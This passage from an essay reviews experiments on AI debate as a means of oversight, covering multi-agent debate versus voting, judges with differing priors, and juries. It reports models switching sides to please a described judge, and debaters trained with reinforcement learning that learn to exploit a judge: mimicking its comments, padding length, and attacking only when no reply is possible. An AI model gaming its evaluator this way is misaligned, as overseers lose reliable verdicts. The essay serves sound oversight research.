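This filter kept questions on which all four models had settled views, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. But it recorded only which side a model took. A model could pass whether it was 55% or 95% confident in its answer, so the record doesn't contain the probabilities that Aumann's theorem is about.

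In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's recorded belief. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vengeful judge. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely did so when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), both in debates and when a model argued alone.

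These results suggest that a debater free to choose its own answer, as Irving and his co-authors wanted, may still choose the answer it expects the judge to accept.

The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that was told to be objective and given no personality to imitate. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. When speeches were simultaneous, every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge also read the arguments in both orders.

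All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. They plot separate ratings for arguments with and against a model's beliefs, but don't state the size of the gap. Overall ratings ranged from 111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That difference corresponds to a 76% chance of winning, and o3 won 80% of the debates between the two. The significance tests reported for the debates compare models with one another, rather than arguments with and against a model's beliefs.

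The judge's views may explain much of the advantage. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The filter had kept questions on which models tend to have firm opinions, and Haiku may often have shared the debaters' opinions, in which case a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too.

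A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared the quality of individual arguments. In each pair, the same model had argued for and against its own belief on one question. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which argument was which, and it tended to rate the one *against* that model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported (*p* < 0.0001 for each).

Three comparisons per model and question would make 1,740 in total, enough for a preference of only 55% to 45% to reach that level of significance. Carro and colleagues give an exact share for one further question, about which argument was less aggressive. GPT-5-chat chose the argument against the model's belief 46.4% of the time, close to half.

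One explanation they suggest is that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories, as it seems to in people. The results may also differ because Haiku decided which side was right after a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat rated single arguments. A careful argument for accepting a bribe could be clearer than a casual one against it and still be unconvincing.

Success with the judge suggests that a debater believes what it argues, but a well-made argument suggests that it doesn't. When debaters took turns instead of speaking simultaneously, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings.

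The inference would be simpler with two copies of one model, because if they share a belief about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be arguing against it. Suppose the copy arguing for its belief wins 64% of the time, as it would with a 100-point Elo advantage. The judge should then multiply the odds that the model believes the winning side by 64/36, or about 1.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to 64%. An honest, neutral estimate from another copy would take less computation and be more informative.

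### Copies that cooperate

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a non-competitive procedure in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A majority vote decides the final answer. The copies have no assigned sides, so any remaining disagreement isn't strategic. Convergence is the aim here, whereas experimenters in 2026 had to prevent it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in an adversarial debate.

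In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared several forms of debate among copies of a model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers, to test whether discussion adds anything to the vote. They used five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions ranging from arithmetic to medicine.

A single Qwen copy averaged 72% correct across the seven sets. The best form of debate reached 74%, and voting without discussion reached 77%. For Llama, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Debate beat voting on some sets, such as common-sense questions for Qwen, where it reached 86% against 83% for voting. But on arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with voting and 84% with the best form of debate. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the sets, debate and voting scored within two percentage points of each other.

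### Why the average belief doesn't move

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how copies update their answers. Each copy keeps a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the copy's total count. Suppose each of five copies starts with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After seeing all five answers, including its own, each copy adds one to the matching count for each answer it saw.

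1. On average, three of the five answers are right.
2. The count for the right answer therefore rises from 3 to 6 on average, while the total rises from 5 to 10.
3. The average belief in the right answer is 6/10, which is still 60%.

In a particular debate, the belief usually moves. It rises to 80% if all five copies happen to answer correctly and falls to 30% if none do, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. More generally, if a copy has a total count of S, believes the right answer with probability *p*, and sees *n* answers, its expected new belief is

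(*p*S + *np*) / (S + *n*) = *p*

The step from *n* answers to *np* correct ones assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it hears, including itself. Choi and colleagues show that this is true when all the copies start with identical beliefs, which serve as their common prior, and all hear each other. The condition can fail if each copy hears only its neighbours, because some copies then see more correct answers than others and their beliefs diverge.

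If the five copies are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they discuss the question for one round before voting, the counting model gives 67%. The discussion moves all five copies in the same direction, sometimes the wrong one, so their votes are less likely to correct each other's errors.

A flat average may look like good Bayesian behaviour, because a Bayesian never expects new evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. But Choi and colleagues track belief in the right answer, which evidence should raise on average. Suppose a copy thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely and then reads a report that is right 70% of the time. If the true answer is "yes", the report has a 70% chance of raising the copy's belief in "yes" to 70% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is

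0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

The same is true of its belief in "no" if the true answer is "no". The copy expects no change on average because it doesn't know which answer is right, but an observer who knows expects the copy's belief in that answer to rise by eight points. Bayesians who pool real private evidence should therefore gain confidence in the truth on average.

The counting model lacks this gain because each answer in it is a random draw from a belief that all the copies already share, and so isn't evidence about the question. An ideal Bayesian who knew this would ignore the answers. The copies treat them as new observations, so their beliefs change randomly without becoming more accurate on average.

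Real copies sometimes have useful information for each other. On arithmetic, a single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time and a vote among five was right 99% of the time, so a copy that read all five answers and adopted the most common one would also have been right 99% of the time. But the copies' average accuracy was 54% in the first debate round and 49% in the fifth. Flat accuracy across rounds can therefore mean that the copies had no evidence to exchange or, as on arithmetic, that they exchanged it and failed to use it.

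On four of the multiple-choice sets, Qwen's average accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value over five rounds, as the theorem predicts. But on formal logic, it fell from 49% to 40%.

Choi and colleagues also tested the prediction directly on formal logic, using a form of debate in which each copy received responses from only some of the others. They ran the next round five times from the same starting point and compared its average accuracy with the previous round's. Across six comparisons covering both models, the two figures differed by at most about two percentage points.

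### Giving better answers more weight

The average stays flat because a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. To see how much this matters, Choi and colleagues made each copy keep its answer once it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68% instead of 50%. This method isn't practical because the experimenters must already know the answers.

They then used the majority answer as a substitute for the correct one. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These changes raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 75% and 76%, still below the 77% from voting without discussion.

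In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had copies state their confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. If confident answers are right more often and the copies give them more weight, the average belief in the right answer rises. In the earlier example, suppose the three right answers have a weight of 1.2 each and the two wrong ones 0.8 each. The count for the right answer becomes 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 out of 10.2, so the belief rises from 60% to about 65%.

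This is closer to the exchange Aumann described, where people announce probabilities. It works only if the stated confidence is informative, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the copies with a logarithmic reward for confidence that matched their accuracy, and another reward for giving the right answer after reading what the others wrote. This training rewarded honest reports of confidence, unlike the betting in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment.

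Zhu and colleagues also made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and picking five that included as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The martingale property still holds because the copies update in the same way as before.

The proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. This assumption is doubtful because picking varied answers discards information about how common each one was. If six of the ten samples agree and the other four are all different, the debate starts with one copy for each of five answers, and the most common answer no longer has more support than the others. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the improvement from debating was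 only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, debates that started with varied answers did worse than simple voting for both models.

Combining varied answers with trained confidence gave better results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in training, Qwen's accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for voting, and Llama's was 35.2%, compared with 29.0%. On MMLU, the combination beat voting by less than one percentage point for both models.

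Some of the improvement may have come just from training the copies to choose correct answers. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained other copies without the reward for accurate confidence. When both groups started with varied answers, the copies rewarded for accurate confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons across the two models and eight sets of questions, though often by only a point or two.

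Copies that compete for a verdict would have a reason to state a confidence of 10 every time, and a listener trained to trust high numbers would be easy to mislead.

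## Experiments on judges with different priors, 2025 and 2026

A judge's prior can change the verdict even if she reasons perfectly, but that calculation doesn't show how people respond to an actual debate. Two research groups recruited people with opposing beliefs and asked them the same question before and after showing them a debate between two copies of a model.

### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

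In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These participants judged whether claims were true, such as that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round. The debaters could cite both reliable and misleading web sources, but the judge saw only what they cited.

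For comparison, the same people also judged claims after talking to a single adviser. The adviser was another copy of GPT-4o, and it argued for the right answer about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
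| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the gap between them stayed at about two points. The gap was small to begin with because a person's general view of the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who trusts masks can still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

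Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to the adviser, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The gain for mainstream judges is large mainly because they did so badly with the adviser. When the adviser wrongly contradicted a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

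The comparison also favours debate because of how the researchers selected participants. After the adviser sessions, they chose 51 of the 68 people for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection doesn't affect the before-and-after figures for debate, but it makes the comparison with the adviser less reliable.

Judges' initial confidence seems to have mattered more than their group. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. An ideal Bayesian would also need stronger evidence to abandon a wrong answer she was more confident in.

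### Questions on which a false belief matters

For their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues chose questions where a general belief would affect the specific answer. They wrote a true and a false general statement about each of ten scientific and technological developments, then ten pairs of narrower statements that fitted them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, the country banned such flights, which restricted an existing market.

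The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had to argue consistently so that they wouldn't converge on one position, so the copy defending the false statement had to defend the false general belief too. In the debate about supersonic flight, one copy described Concorde's commercial service, and the other answered that a government can't ban something that "doesn't functionally exist".

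Among 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The individual changes suggest that the debate did more than confuse people into guessing. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. The rise in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The adviser changed more minds, but less usefully. It led 16 of 39 people to correct a wrong answer and 18 of 41 to give up a right one. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73% with the adviser and from 58% to 68% with debate.

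Splitting the debate group by general belief gives the following results.

| General belief | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The gap narrowed from 42 percentage points to 26, although neither group's improvement was statistically significant. People with the false belief improved more, largely because more of them started with a wrong answer. Debate corrected 13 of the 36 wrong answers in that group and 6 of the 18 in the other, about a third in both. In this small sample, the general belief strongly affected people's initial answers but had little effect on how often debate corrected the wrong ones. Most people with the false belief still gave the wrong answer after the debate.

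Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. After a debate on American policy in the 1970s, for instance, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They answered 50.6% of the original questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the new ones correctly after it. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. The benefit may carry over, but this experiment was too small to show it. The result wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15 to +13 percentage points.

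### Models in the judge's seat

Human judges are slow and expensive, so automated debate training relies on models instead. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not help them much.

| Judge, with no assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
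| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small open model, did no better than guessing after reading the debates. Much stronger models have since replaced these judges and might respond differently.

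The researchers put the true or false general belief in the judge's prompt to give the models mistaken priors. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

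It is hard to tell whether these judges had priors or were playing a part. Their prompt told them to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might see these instructions as conflicting. A judge that keeps giving the wrong answer may be obeying the first instruction, just as a debater defends its assigned side whatever it believes.

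Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed personas based on their human participants, including age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. The human participants were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

The personas made GPT-4o a better judge, but they didn't make it agree with the person more often. After debates, its verdicts matched the human's 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. A model told to hold someone's beliefs therefore can't yet replace that person in tests of how priors affect verdicts.

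The same limitation applies to the study's climate claims, which the researchers tested only on model judges. With these claims too, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debates gave more stable results.

### Voting and juries

To estimate what voting among several judges would add, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people (*p* = .028 for both increases).

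Judges were right more often when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, 61% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75.

Much of the benefit of voting is what you would expect if people made independent mistakes. In the three experiments that supplied these voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. In the experiment where people discussed the debate in small groups, the discussion added no further benefit, with accuracy at 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

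Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. Weighted voting reached 86.1% accuracy in groups where most members held the true general belief, but only 44.4% in groups where most held the false one. Adding judges can also lower accuracy. If each judge independently has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Tests with model judges give some support to the claim about diversity. Increasing a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven made no significant difference to its accuracy, regardless of how the panel reached its decision.

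In panels of seven copies of one model that discussed the debate, outnumbered judges who held the true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, the two rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

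Seven railway engineers voting on the metro would probably all use much the same reference class. Adding software managers would introduce a second reference class, but the verdict would then depend on how many of each group the city invited.

### Debaters that learn a judge's errors

Neither group of researchers trained its debaters to win. Such training gives a model many chances to learn to exploit a particular judge's systematic errors.

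In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues first trained a solver alone, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge accepted its answer. The solver learned to add comments that looked like the judge's own, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic trained alongside it, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

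But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them. Instructions didn't restrain the critics, since those told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like those told to attack.

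Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a similar pattern on competition mathematics. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to approve the solution first and attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. They suggest penalizing critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. Their main results come from a single training run for each set-up.

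In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several speeches and keeping the one that did best with the judge. When this led debaters to exploit the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Improving both sides worked about as well as improving only the solver against a fixed critic, which suggests that self-play added little. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs in which a fixed critic was no better than none.

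*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Compared with hearing only the solver, hearing a solver and a critic debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

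Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. If it is right, debate should help least with disputes over reference classes. When a critic points to an input that makes a program produce the wrong output, the judge can check by running it. She has no similar test when a critic says that a driverless metro is really a software project, and it isn't clear that the critic is any better than she is at choosing the reference class.

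### Forecasts and base rates

Every question so far in this section had a known answer, because the researchers needed one to score the judges. Carro and colleagues explain that subjects on which people have strong priors, such as divisive political issues, often have no agreed answer. Their experiment and the COVID-19 study therefore test whether debate corrects false beliefs. Learning about Concorde can correct a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked, but a judge who compares the metro with railways may have every fact right, so no single fact would correct her.

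Forecasting questions are a closer match, since their answers are unknown when the questions are asked but become known later. No published experiment seems to have put a judge in front of debaters who disagree about a base rate. The nearest, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), had models exchange forecasts on 202 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with no judge and no assigned sides.

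Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and revised their own. The researchers scored the median of the three forecasts by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the same background information, the exchange improved the average score from 0.501 to 0.481 (*p* = .017), which is like raising the probability given to the true outcome from about 61% to 62%. When the group was three copies of one of these models, the score worsened slightly, from 0.525 to 0.545, but this could be chance. The mixed group's improvement could be chance too, because the researchers ran four such tests without adjusting for it.

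One would expect this if copies with the same documents share a prior and have no new information to exchange. It also fits the counting model of Choi and colleagues, in which copies exchange answers without becoming more accurate on average. But copies might also fail to benefit because they make the same mistakes, or because they use each other's reasoning badly.

Schneider and Schramm tried to separate these explanations by giving each copy different background information, so that the copies would have something to exchange. The copies' scores still didn't improve. But the information hadn't made individual forecasts significantly better either, so the test shows little about whether copies can pool what they know.

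Another approach is to ask a model where forecasters would disagree. In one prompt from *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), the model must imagine a room of expert forecasters, describe which evidence they would weigh differently, and state the questions that divide them. Each question must be neutral and factual, such as whether some event will happen. For the metro, "Will the control software be delivered on time?" would qualify, and the city could eventually check the answer. A question about whether the metro is more like a railway or a software project would not qualify.

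A test of how a judge's prior affects such a debate would need to record her opinion throughout. *LLM-judged policy debates*, a proposal on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, would do this. A model judge would state its position before two debaters begin and again after each of three rounds, possibly with a score from 0 to 100. The idea is that debaters could point the judge to expert findings that conflict with the conventional view it starts from.

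Researchers could use the same procedure on building projects whose results the judges don't know, giving some judges the railway record beforehand and others the software record. They could then test whether the two groups converge and whether they move towards the actual outcomes. Researchers would also have to keep the debaters from exploiting the judges. One reader of the proposal objected that models are so easy to manipulate that the debaters would end up searching for phrases that trigger the verdict they want.
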